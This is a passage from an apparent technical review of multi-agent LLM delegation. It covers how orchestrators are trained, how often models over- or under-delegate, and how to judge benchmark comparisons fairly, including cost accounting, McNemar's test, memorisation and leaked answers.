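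Moonshot also limits the time a run can take, measured in critical steps. Each stage's count is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the orchestrator takes one step and three workers take 12, 5 and 4, the stage has 13 critical steps, although the agents took 22 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two halves of six steps would reduce the count to 7. Adding a fourth worker to repeat the four-step search wouldn't change the count, so the limit teaches the orchestrator to save time but doesn't discourage it from spending tokens on useless workers.

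The training tasks also favour delegation. Many involve broad searches, long documents or large downloads that one agent could hardly finish within its limits. The prompts never mention working in parallel, so the model has to discover that it helps. Accuracy and the number of parallel workers both rose during training, as we would expect on such tasks. The finished swarm scored higher than a single agent on broad searches (an F1 score of 79.0 against 72.8), but Moonshot's comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having workers.

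### Crediting single decisions

Later methods are designed to give the orchestrator more precise feedback. *E³-Orch* (2026) also freezes the workers, but it branches a run at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the alternatives by performance, cost and whether the plan is complete. In the river example, the orchestrator could ask for the countries along the Nile in one branch and the countries in its basin in another. If only the second branch leads to the wrong river, the wording of that subtask is the likely cause.

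Running every branch to the end takes a lot of compute. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) instead uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to score each decision on how well formed, valid and useful it looks, without running any workers. This saves compute, but a decision can look sensible and still be wrong. For example, a judge model with no information about the novel *The Night We Met* might well approve a subtask about the song of the same name.

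Three other methods adjust the feedback. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates planning into two stages, splitting the task and organising the workers, so that each gets its own learning signal. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* uses the workers' reports as feedback during training, because the final score arrives only after several workers have finished, often after dozens of steps each. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) keeps a single score for the whole run, but the score includes rewards for correct format, parallel calls and efficiency as well as accuracy.

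More precise feedback won't stop redefinition if the training questions are about familiar facts. GPT-5 usually guessed the medium of a title correctly for older books but incorrectly for new ones. On questions about older books, a reward for correct final answers would probably strengthen the habit of guessing. To learn when to leave a detail open, an orchestrator needs training questions on which its guesses are wrong.

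### Learning from examples

Developers can also fine-tune a model to imitate records of good delegation. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, did this for hard search questions. They wrote instructions that addressed several known problems with handoffs. The orchestrator had to explain why each subtask mattered, what it had already established and what remained uncertain. Workers had to cite a source for every important conclusion. Lan and colleagues then kept only the runs that had a correct final answer and no invented citations or repeated tool calls.

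Some of the examples paired a strong orchestrator with weaker workers, whose mistakes forced it to check more. The trained model seems to have learned to check its workers' reports. On GAIA, 26% of the orchestrator's tool calls opened web pages and only 11% were searches, because it tended to follow the links in those reports.

The base model, Tongyi DeepResearch, never called a worker under the same instructions and scored 43.4% on BrowseComp. After training, it scored 68.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 delegated without explicit training, so Lan and colleagues' conclusion that delegation requires it doesn't hold for every model. On 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek scored 47.7% without workers, 50.0% with a bare tool for calling them, and 57.7% with the full instructions. The first gain is too small to mean much, but the second suggests that better-written subtasks and reports matter more than access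 to workers.

The 25-point gain from training isn't all due to delegation either. With workers switched off, the trained model scored 52.0% on the 200 questions and the base model 43.5%, so about a third of the gain came from better research in general. The rest came when the trained model could use workers, each with its own context, while the base model had only one context and no way to compress it. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context differently, scored 67.9% on BrowseComp. Training can make a small model delegate well, but delegation was not the only way to reach that score.

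### What current models choose

For their MS-Eval tests, Ding and colleagues labelled 89 of the 166 office tasks as needing workers and 77 as not needing them. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which the model called no worker. The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it called at least one. Workers that only plan don't count. The last column, calculated from these two rates, is the share of all tasks on which the model made the wrong choice.

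| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 48% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 35% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 47% |

Always delegating would be wrong on 46% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 were each wrong slightly more often. GPT-5.6 Sol called workers about as often when the task needed them as when it didn't. The other models called workers somewhat more often when the task needed them, but they differed from one another mostly in how often they delegated overall.

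Instructions easily shift this willingness. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could choose only among general-purpose workers, it under-delegated on 52.8% of the tasks that needed workers and over-delegated on 9.0% of those that didn't. When it was given a list of specialists, such as a financial analyst and a literature researcher, the two rates nearly swapped (see table), but its share of wrong choices hardly changed.

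These labels record what the annotators thought would be efficient, not what raised accuracy. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' plan for each task, and it followed the plans closely. Its success rate on the delegated tasks was about the same as a single agent's. On the tasks it completed, it needed about 13% fewer critical steps but cost 3.2 times as much. For this model at least, near-perfect choices about when and what to delegate saved time but did not improve accuracy.

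Across all eight models, Ding and colleagues found 625 runs that improved on the single agent in success, cost or speed, and 703 that did worse. In 305 of the 625, the main agent never used a worker, so much of the apparent benefit of delegation had some other cause.

*SwarmBench* tests orchestrators that must delegate. They can't use tools or answer the question themselves, and they don't see all of the material. They create workers and choose a model for each from a fixed pool. The 400 problems cover eight kinds of task, including web searches to fill in a table, long surveys and a treasure hunt. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score (50.5), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43.5).

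Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to orchestrate, came ninth of ten on *SwarmBench* with a score of 32.8. It also came ninth on the web searches, scoring 12.1 against GPT-5.4's 38.7, although broad search was part of its training. Learned delegation may not transfer to a new setup, since K2.5 had learned to delegate to fixed versions of itself and *SwarmBench* used its own harness and workers. General ability may also matter more than training in delegation.

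An LLM judge rated how well each model split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining was consistently the weakest skill, and its scores fell most on long surveys and web searches. In the model of one delegated item, k represents this step. The result fits the finding by Hirsch and colleagues that research agents make more mistakes when they combine sources than when they condense one page.

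*SwarmBench* also includes a way to improve orchestrators without training, by adding lessons from past runs to their context, including notes on what each worker model is good at. This raised performance on several tasks. But such text has limits. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, automated optimisation of prompts and tools left orchestration errors about as common as before.

### Structured handoffs and errors in the plan

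Developers can also set a fixed format for messages between agents. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this with a planner, an executor and a critic, which answered multiple-choice questions in turn. All three saw the question, and each could change the answer it received. In the simple version, each agent just passed on its output, while the structured version used a consistent message format and recorded each agent's answer.

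Structure raised accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three tests. It lowered accuracy in five, by at most 2.3 points. The largest gain was 36 points, when Claude filled all three roles on programming questions.

However, most of that gain probably did not come from the handoffs. Claude alone answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly. As the planner, the first agent to act in the structured systems, it answered 96% correctly before any handoff. A better prompt or a clearer answer format could explain the improvement, and both would help a single agent too.

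Barrak also concludes that most lasting errors begin with the planner. The planner's error rate on standardised exam questions ranged from 7% with Gemini to 40% with GPT-4o, and later agents rarely corrected a wrong answer. But the "plan" was a first attempt at the whole question, so the method attributed an error to the planner even when the question was too hard for all three agents. The results therefore show that later agents tend to keep an early wrong answer, but not that bad subtasks cause most failures in delegating systems. The experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which a stronger orchestrator helped far more than a stronger worker, is better evidence for that claim.

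### A shrinking gain in coding

If single agents are catching up, subagents should help less with each new model. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang tested this on three successive OpenAI models. The models had to write whole programs from a description, and hidden tests scored the results. In ProgramBench, one of the two benchmarks, the agent could also run the original program and compare its output with that of its own program. The main agent could start up to 20 subagents at once but didn't have to.

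The table gives the change in the percentage of tests passed on ProgramBench, compared with a single agent. Thirty tasks were a random sample, and sixteen were hard tasks. The last column shows the effect of telling a single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code, and to check its own program against the results.

| Model | Subagents, random tasks | Cost, random tasks | Subagents, hard tasks | Instruction only, hard tasks |
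|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.2 | 3.2 times | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +1.5 | 3.1 times | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +4.7 | 2.6 times | +2.8 | −1.5 |

On the other benchmark, NL2Repo, subagents added 2.9 points at 3.8 times the cost. A single agent with the same budget did at least as well on both benchmarks.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction recovered about three quarters of the average gain from subagents, while raising the cost by 50% instead of 275%. Lyu and colleagues say it helped because the single agent had been stopping too soon. In all 17 runs they read by hand, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. On one database task, the single agent passed 47% of the tests without the instruction and 75% with it, compared with 77% when subagents were used.

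But a few tasks account for much of this. The median gain from the instruction was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 from subagents. With GPT-6 Sol, the instruction did almost nothing while subagents still added six points, so stopping early can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence that the gain from delegating is shrinking is also mixed. On the sixteen hard tasks, the gain fell from 8.8 points to 2.8, and GPT-6.1 Sol worked much longer on its own before stopping. In the random sample, the gain grew, though one task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points. On the ten hard tasks in that sample, all of which are among the sixteen, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points. Two runs of the same system on one task differ by about seven points on average, so neither trend is reliable.

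Lyu and colleagues also tested whether short contexts could help without subagents. When a single agent's progress had slowed after 8 to 12 hours, they gave its code to a new session with an empty conversation. In all six comparisons, new sessions improved the code faster over the first hour than continuing the old conversation did, but they ended clearly ahead in only one. At equal cost, a new team of subagents improved the same code no more than new sessions did.

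Models showed some of the same habits here as in the office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in every run where it was allowed to. MiniMax-M3 never delegated on two hard tasks, although the same instruction led Claude Opus 5.5 to start several subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 thus showed the same habits in different harnesses, which suggests that training shaped those habits.

### From programs to questions

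The size of these gains doesn't carry over to question answering. Programs consist of parts that must work together, and an agent can break one part while editing another. Lyu and colleagues point out that parallel search needs less integration and that its results are easier to check, so workers may help more there. But combining results isn't always easy, as the river example and the low marks for this step in *SwarmBench* show.

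If a single agent stops searching early, workers may score higher simply because they keep searching. Anthropic found that its single agent stopped well short of its token limit on most BrowseComp questions. A fair comparison would therefore include a single agent told to check its work, with an instruction such as "make sure all three figures count the river, not the basin".

That instruction may not work as well for a search agent as it did on ProgramBench, because a search agent has no original program to test its answer against. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which also don't supply an original program, Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to check every example in the description, and it scored lower on all four. A search agent can get new evidence from a second source, but that source may repeat the same mistake.

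Single agents have improved at search. Moonshot's July announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4% in a single million-token context without compaction, and 91.2% with compaction. Lan and colleagues list the earlier K2.5 at 78.4%, even with context management.

Workers have less room to improve a score of 90%, so the share of remaining errors they remove is a fairer measure. In Anthropic's BrowseComp tests, the best multi-agent system removed 18% of the single agent's errors with Opus 4.6, 44% with Mythos 5 and 33% with Opus 5. The designs and budgets changed between these tests, but there is no sign of a steady decline like the one on the sixteen hard coding tasks.

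Moonshot still offers its swarm with K3, now with up to 300 workers. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page gives speed as the benefit for large searches, with 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent. A better single agent doesn't remove that advantage as long as it has to take its steps one after another.

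## What does a benchmark score for a multi-agent system show?

Most evidence about delegation compares two benchmark scores, one for a single agent and one for a system with several. The gap between them measures the effect of delegation only if the two systems are otherwise alike, and they often aren't. The single agent may have had a worse prompt or a smaller budget. The gap may also be due to chance, or an agent may have memorized the answers or found them online. Readers can check for some of these problems using the published figures.

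### A fair single-agent baseline

Fu and colleagues built a test framework, BenchAgent, to compare agent systems under the same conditions. They ran a single agent and six multi-agent systems on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and question answering, all with GPT-4.1 and with the same tools, scoring and step limits for each agent. In June 2026, they reported that five of the six systems scored 2.56 to 11.29 points below the single agent, and that the sixth, EvoAgent, was too close to the single agent to rank from one run. By October they had run everything three times. EvoAgent now scored 3.05 points above the single agent, and the other five scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below it.

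The five systems appeared to catch up because the averaging method changed. The June figures gave each benchmark equal weight, while the October figures pool all 3,302 questions, so a benchmark with 400 questions counts for much more than AIME, which has 30. With equal weights, the five systems are 2.9 to 11.6 points behind in October, nearly the same range as in June, and EvoAgent's lead shrinks to 1.2 points. About two thirds of EvoAgent's pooled lead comes from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles.

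BenchAgent is good evidence that adding agents to GPT-4.1 seldom helps on questions like these, but it is weaker evidence about search workers. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the only tool was a Python interpreter. On the tenth, HotpotQA, and in a separate test on GAIA, the "single" agent could hand web research to a search helper, so the baseline could delegate too.

Scores also depend on answer format. On HotpotQA, a reply counted as right if its word overlap with the reference answer gave an F1 score of at least 0.3. A reply that contains a one-word reference answer passes if it is five words long (0.33) but fails if it is six (0.29). If only one system's prompt asks for short answers, that system can score higher even if its answers are no more accurate.

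Fu and colleagues also tested a team in Claude Code on GAIA, whose agents were created at run time. The team far outscored the other systems that used GPT-4.1.

| System | Model | GAIA score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | GPT-4.1 | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| Jarvis, best of the six multi-agent systems | GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 332,000 |
| Claude Code team | GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 53,000 |
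| Single agent | GLM-5 | 65.5% | 836,000 |

The Claude Code team had different tools and limits and worked through the questions in batches, so Fu and colleagues treat it as a case study and don't credit its score to any one feature. In the last row, with GLM-5, the single agent did almost as well as the team, which shows how much the choice of model matters. Jarvis's lead also depended on the model. With Qwen3-32B, Jarvis scored 26.1%, below the single agent's 30.9%.

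Some gains are large mainly because the baseline is weak. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes a system that splits a problem into three sub-questions, sends them to GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok-2, and merges the replies with another model call. The system scored 94.0% on 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The best of the three models scored 44.0% on its own, and GPT-4o mini scored 27.7%.

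GPT-4o mini can do much better than that. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that the model scored 87.0% on GSM8K with a plain prompt. The models on their own took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds per GSM8K problem, about as long as they took to pick a letter on a multiple-choice test, so they probably gave a number without writing out any working. ORCH asks each agent for an analysis (roughly 500 words on the multiple-choice tests). Most of the 50-point gain probably comes from this written reasoning, which a single model can also do. Against a baseline of 87.0%, the gain would be seven points, at about three times the cost of asking all three models once.

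### Tokens, money and time

Even with a fair baseline, a team may score higher only because it spends more. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares teams with single agents on building 50 web applications from descriptions. The score is the average share of tests that an application passes. These are coding tasks, but the same accounting for spending applies to question answering.

| Model and effort | Set-up | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
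|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 75 min |
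| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174 min |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Of the four differences in score, only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant.

Whether that gain is worth its cost depends on what else the money could buy. Compared with a single Sol agent at medium effort, the team scored 7.3 points higher for an extra $1.85, and a single Sol agent at higher effort scored 11.4 points higher for an extra $3.60. The team cost slightly less per added point and took a third of the time. But a single Opus agent at medium effort cost $4.08 and scored higher than any of the Sol set-ups, including the team that cost twice as much.

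The same run can compare differently with others on tokens, money and time. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Cached tokens are text that the model processed in an earlier call. Providers charge less for them, so a fair account lists them separately. Teams also aren't always faster. At maximum effort, Sol's team worked in parallel and saved ten minutes, while Opus's team, whose lead agent sent out builders and testers in successive waves, took more than twice as long as the single agent.

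A researcher can also spend extra money on running one agent several times. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically designed multi-agent systems with self-consistency, in which one model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. The multi-agent systems consistently did worse, including on the search questions of BrowseComp-Plus, and cost up to ten times as much. On one dataset, systems designed by experts beat the automatically designed ones, so poor design was part of the reason for the weak results.

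Repeated attempts aren't always the best use of a budget. In Tran and Kiela's equal-budget experiment, picking from several independent answers did no better than one longer run, so a comparison should include both methods.

### Relative gains

Anthropic published a relative gain of 90.2% over a single agent without the underlying scores. The gain could be a rise from 20% to 38%, which removes 22% of the errors, or from 50% to 95%, which removes 90% of them. If the scale ends at 100%, the single agent must have scored below 53%, since a higher score couldn't rise by 90.2%.

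*OxyGent* (2026), which describes a framework for building multi-agent systems, gives both scores for each of GAIA's three levels of difficulty.

| GAIA level | Single agent | Multi-agent | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 61.3% | 62.4% | 1.1 | 2% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 35.8% | 6.3 | 21% |
| 3 (hardest) | 10.2% | 24.5% | 14.3 | 140% |
| All | 36.2% | 42.2% | 6.0 | 17% |

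A seller could truthfully advertise a 140% gain on the hardest questions, where the system went from 5 to 12 correct answers out of 49. The relative gain on Level 2 was much smaller, but the absolute gain was larger, at ten more correct answers on 159 questions.

The gains Kim and colleagues chart are also relative, so their 75% gain on finance questions from debate meant 26 more correct answers per hundred.

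### Gains and losses on the same questions

Suppose a single agent answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and a delegating system answers 66%. Whether this is a real loss depends on how many questions only one system got right. Suppose only the single agent was right on 20 questions and only the delegating system was right on 12. Both were right or both were wrong on the other 168, so those questions don't favour either system.

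McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the result changed. If delegation made no difference, each of the 32 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. Call the number of losses b and the number of gains c. Over many repetitions, b − c would average zero, with a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing b − c by that standard deviation and squaring the result gives McNemar's statistic:

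(b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 12)² / (20 + 12) = 64 / 32 = 2.0.

The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if delegation makes no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which requires a statistic above 3.84. A statistic of 2.0 gives p ≈ 0.16. The formula is an approximation, and with so few changed questions it gives a p-value that is slightly too low. The exact coin-toss calculation gives p ≈ 0.22.

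The four-point drop is therefore weak evidence that delegation hurts, but it doesn't show that delegation is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 9.5 points to a gain of 1.5. If the system had lost eight correct answers and gained none, accuracy would also have fallen by four points, but the statistic would have been 8.0 and p about 0.005.

In Zhou and Chan's results, adding a module that chose which model should split the problem and which should merge the replies raised ORCH's score on 300 multiple-choice questions from 81.3% to 82.0%. Chance could explain that gain, because ORCH got 15 questions right that it had missed without the module and missed 13 that it had got right, so the statistic is only 0.14 and p is 0.71. On GSM8K, ORCH alone solved 151 problems and the best single model alone solved one. Chance can't explain that difference, but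 the test doesn't show whether the single model had a fair prompt.

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four different models propose answers and vote on them. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the group scored 87.4% and the best single model scored 85.9%. The difference is three questions, with an exact p-value of 0.63, the value that ten gains and seven losses would give.

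McNemar's test requires answers that are either right or wrong. For partial scores, such as those in the web application tests, Vals AI used a paired t-test, which compares the average difference per task with how much the differences vary. Sol's gain at medium effort had p = 0.005, which stays below 0.05 after multiplying by four to correct for the four comparisons. Opus's 3.4-point gain at maximum effort was not significant, but its confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +8.3, so a useful gain is still possible.

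Vals AI ran each set-up once, so its results don't show how much a score varies between runs on the same tasks. Finding out whether a result holds for other tasks requires testing on more tasks. In the three BenchAgent runs, the single agent got between 355 and 365 of 400 questions right on one reading benchmark, a difference of 2.5 percentage points with no change to the set-up. Many of the reported gains from delegation are no larger than that difference.

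### What the model already knows

*LiveBrowseComp* shows how much of a search score can come from memory. It gives scores for the same models with and without tools, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without and 69.8% with. The scores with tools are close, but searching added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

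Counting the best of four attempts overstates what a model reliably knows. If every question had the same chance of success on each attempt, a model that was right 14% of the time would answer 44.5% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. Still, any advantage from memory can distort a test of delegation. An orchestrator that already suspects the answer can put the right name into its subtask, as GPT-5 did with older books' authors.

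The same researchers also let agents search a fixed set of documents after removing every one that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 26.1% without tools but only 6.2% with this search, and all six got worse. With nothing to confirm their first idea, the agents apparently followed misleading pages and gave up answers they could have recalled. A worker that finds nothing could likewise lead an orchestrator to abandon a correct guess, though the experiment tested only single agents.

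To reduce the role of memory, they wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model they tested without tools scored below 2%. With tools, ten of the eleven models scored 23 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14 points lower. The new questions were about as hard for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

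The models' ranking changed as well. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek V3.2 by 16.6 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by 3.7 on the new questions. If memory can reverse the ranking of two models, it might also reverse that of two designs. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, delegation tied with the single agent on old facts and fell behind only on new ones.

The test set described in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) stays current by retiring old questions and adding others based on newer facts. The leading models of mid-2026 correctly answered fewer than half of its questions with web tools and fewer than 11% without them.

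### Answers that agents find online

Benchmark questions and answers end up on the web, where a search agent can find them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, a search result's URL names the benchmark or the question. In the second, a page reveals some of the question's context, which narrows the search. In the most severe, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

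Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its detection of such "unintended solutions". In the best single-agent run, Anthropic found three more cases and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, Anthropic flagged eleven cases, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. Eight of the new answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

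The gap stayed at 2.84 points, but the multi-agent system had a second chance that the single agent did not. If all eleven of its flagged answers had counted as wrong, it would have scored 85.9% and the gap would have been 2.2 points. Leaks may also favour multi-agent systems because more agents open more pages.

Luck probably doesn't explain the gap of 36 questions out of 1,266. By McNemar's formula, the gap would be insignificant only if one system was right and the other wrong on more than 337 questions. The single agent would then have to be right on at least 151 of the 170 questions that the multi-agent system got wrong, which is unlikely because both systems tend to fail on the hardest ones. The case against luck is weaker if all eleven flagged answers are marked wrong, because the gap would then be insignificant if the single agent was right on about half of the questions that the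 multi-agent system got wrong. Neither calculation corrects for the two systems' different budgets.

The Claude Code team's result on GAIA should also be checked for leaked answers. The team scored 60% on the easiest level and 69% on the hardest, while the single agent's score fell from 58% to 19%. The surviving records are incomplete and show only three web searches. The agents read their tasks from local files of GAIA's validation set, whose answers are public. None of this shows that the team saw the answers, but someone should confirm that the files didn't contain them.

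### A comparison that would isolate delegation

None of the experiments so far separates all the ways in which delegation can help or hurt. An experiment that did would give several systems the same model, tools, spending limit, and instructions about the final answer. The systems would search a frozen collection of pages from which the researchers had removed the benchmark's own questions and answers.

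| System | How it works | What a comparison with ordinary delegation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegation | The orchestrator writes subtasks, and fresh workers send short replies | – |
| No tools | One agent answers from memory | How much of the score needs no search |
| Single agent | One agent searches and must check its answer before stopping | The overall effect of delegating |
| Repeated attempts | One agent answers several times, and the most common answer wins | Whether extra attempts do as well as workers |
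| One context | One agent writes the subtasks and does them itself | The effect of separate contexts |
| Human subtasks | Fresh workers receive subtasks written by people | The cost of the orchestrator's wording |
| Informed workers | Workers also receive the user's question | The cost of hiding the question |
| Full evidence | The orchestrator also receives the workers' tool results | The cost of short replies |

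In the one-context system from *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a single agent plays every role in turn within one conversation. It performed about as well as separate agents running on the same model, and it cost less because it could reuse text it had already processed. The paper proves that the two setups are equivalent if each role reads the same text with the same instructions. The proof doesn't cover workers with fresh contexts, because they don't read the same text. If both systems were given the same subtasks, any difference between this one and ordinary delegation would come from separating the contexts.

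The questions should include lists and chains, facts from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, and both precise and ambiguous wording. If delegation changes the result on 16% of questions, as in the example with 20 losses and 12 gains, a study needs about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,100. Eight systems allow many comparisons, so the researchers should name the main one in advance.

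For every handoff, the log should record:

- the subtask word for word, with any name, date or definition that the user's question did not contain;
- the pages the worker opened, the visits that failed, and whether its answer came from a page or from memory;
- the worker's reply, and whether the orchestrator accepted it, rejected it or asked again;
- the answer before and after the final write-up;
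- fresh and cached tokens, money and time.

Every entry also needs an identifier for its question. Fu and colleagues had process records for their systems, but many lacked consistent identifiers, so they couldn't follow the same question through all seven.

With such a log, researchers could measure each factor in q × w × k. Suppose the system must find 1,000 facts. The orchestrator writes 940 subtasks that keep the meaning of the question, workers answer 870 of those correctly, and 850 of the correct replies reach the final answer intact. Then q is 0.94, w is 0.926 and k is 0.977. If a single agent gets 880 of the same facts right, the delegating system gets 30 fewer. Fixing the write-up could recover at most 20 facts, too few to close the gap, while better subtasks could recover up to 60.

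The workers' separate answers are worth keeping too. In the voting experiment by Tian and colleagues, the group got 25 GPQA-Diamond questions wrong, and on 16 of them at least one model had given the right answer. Researchers could feed saved answers back to an orchestrator under different instructions to test the write-up without repeating the searches.
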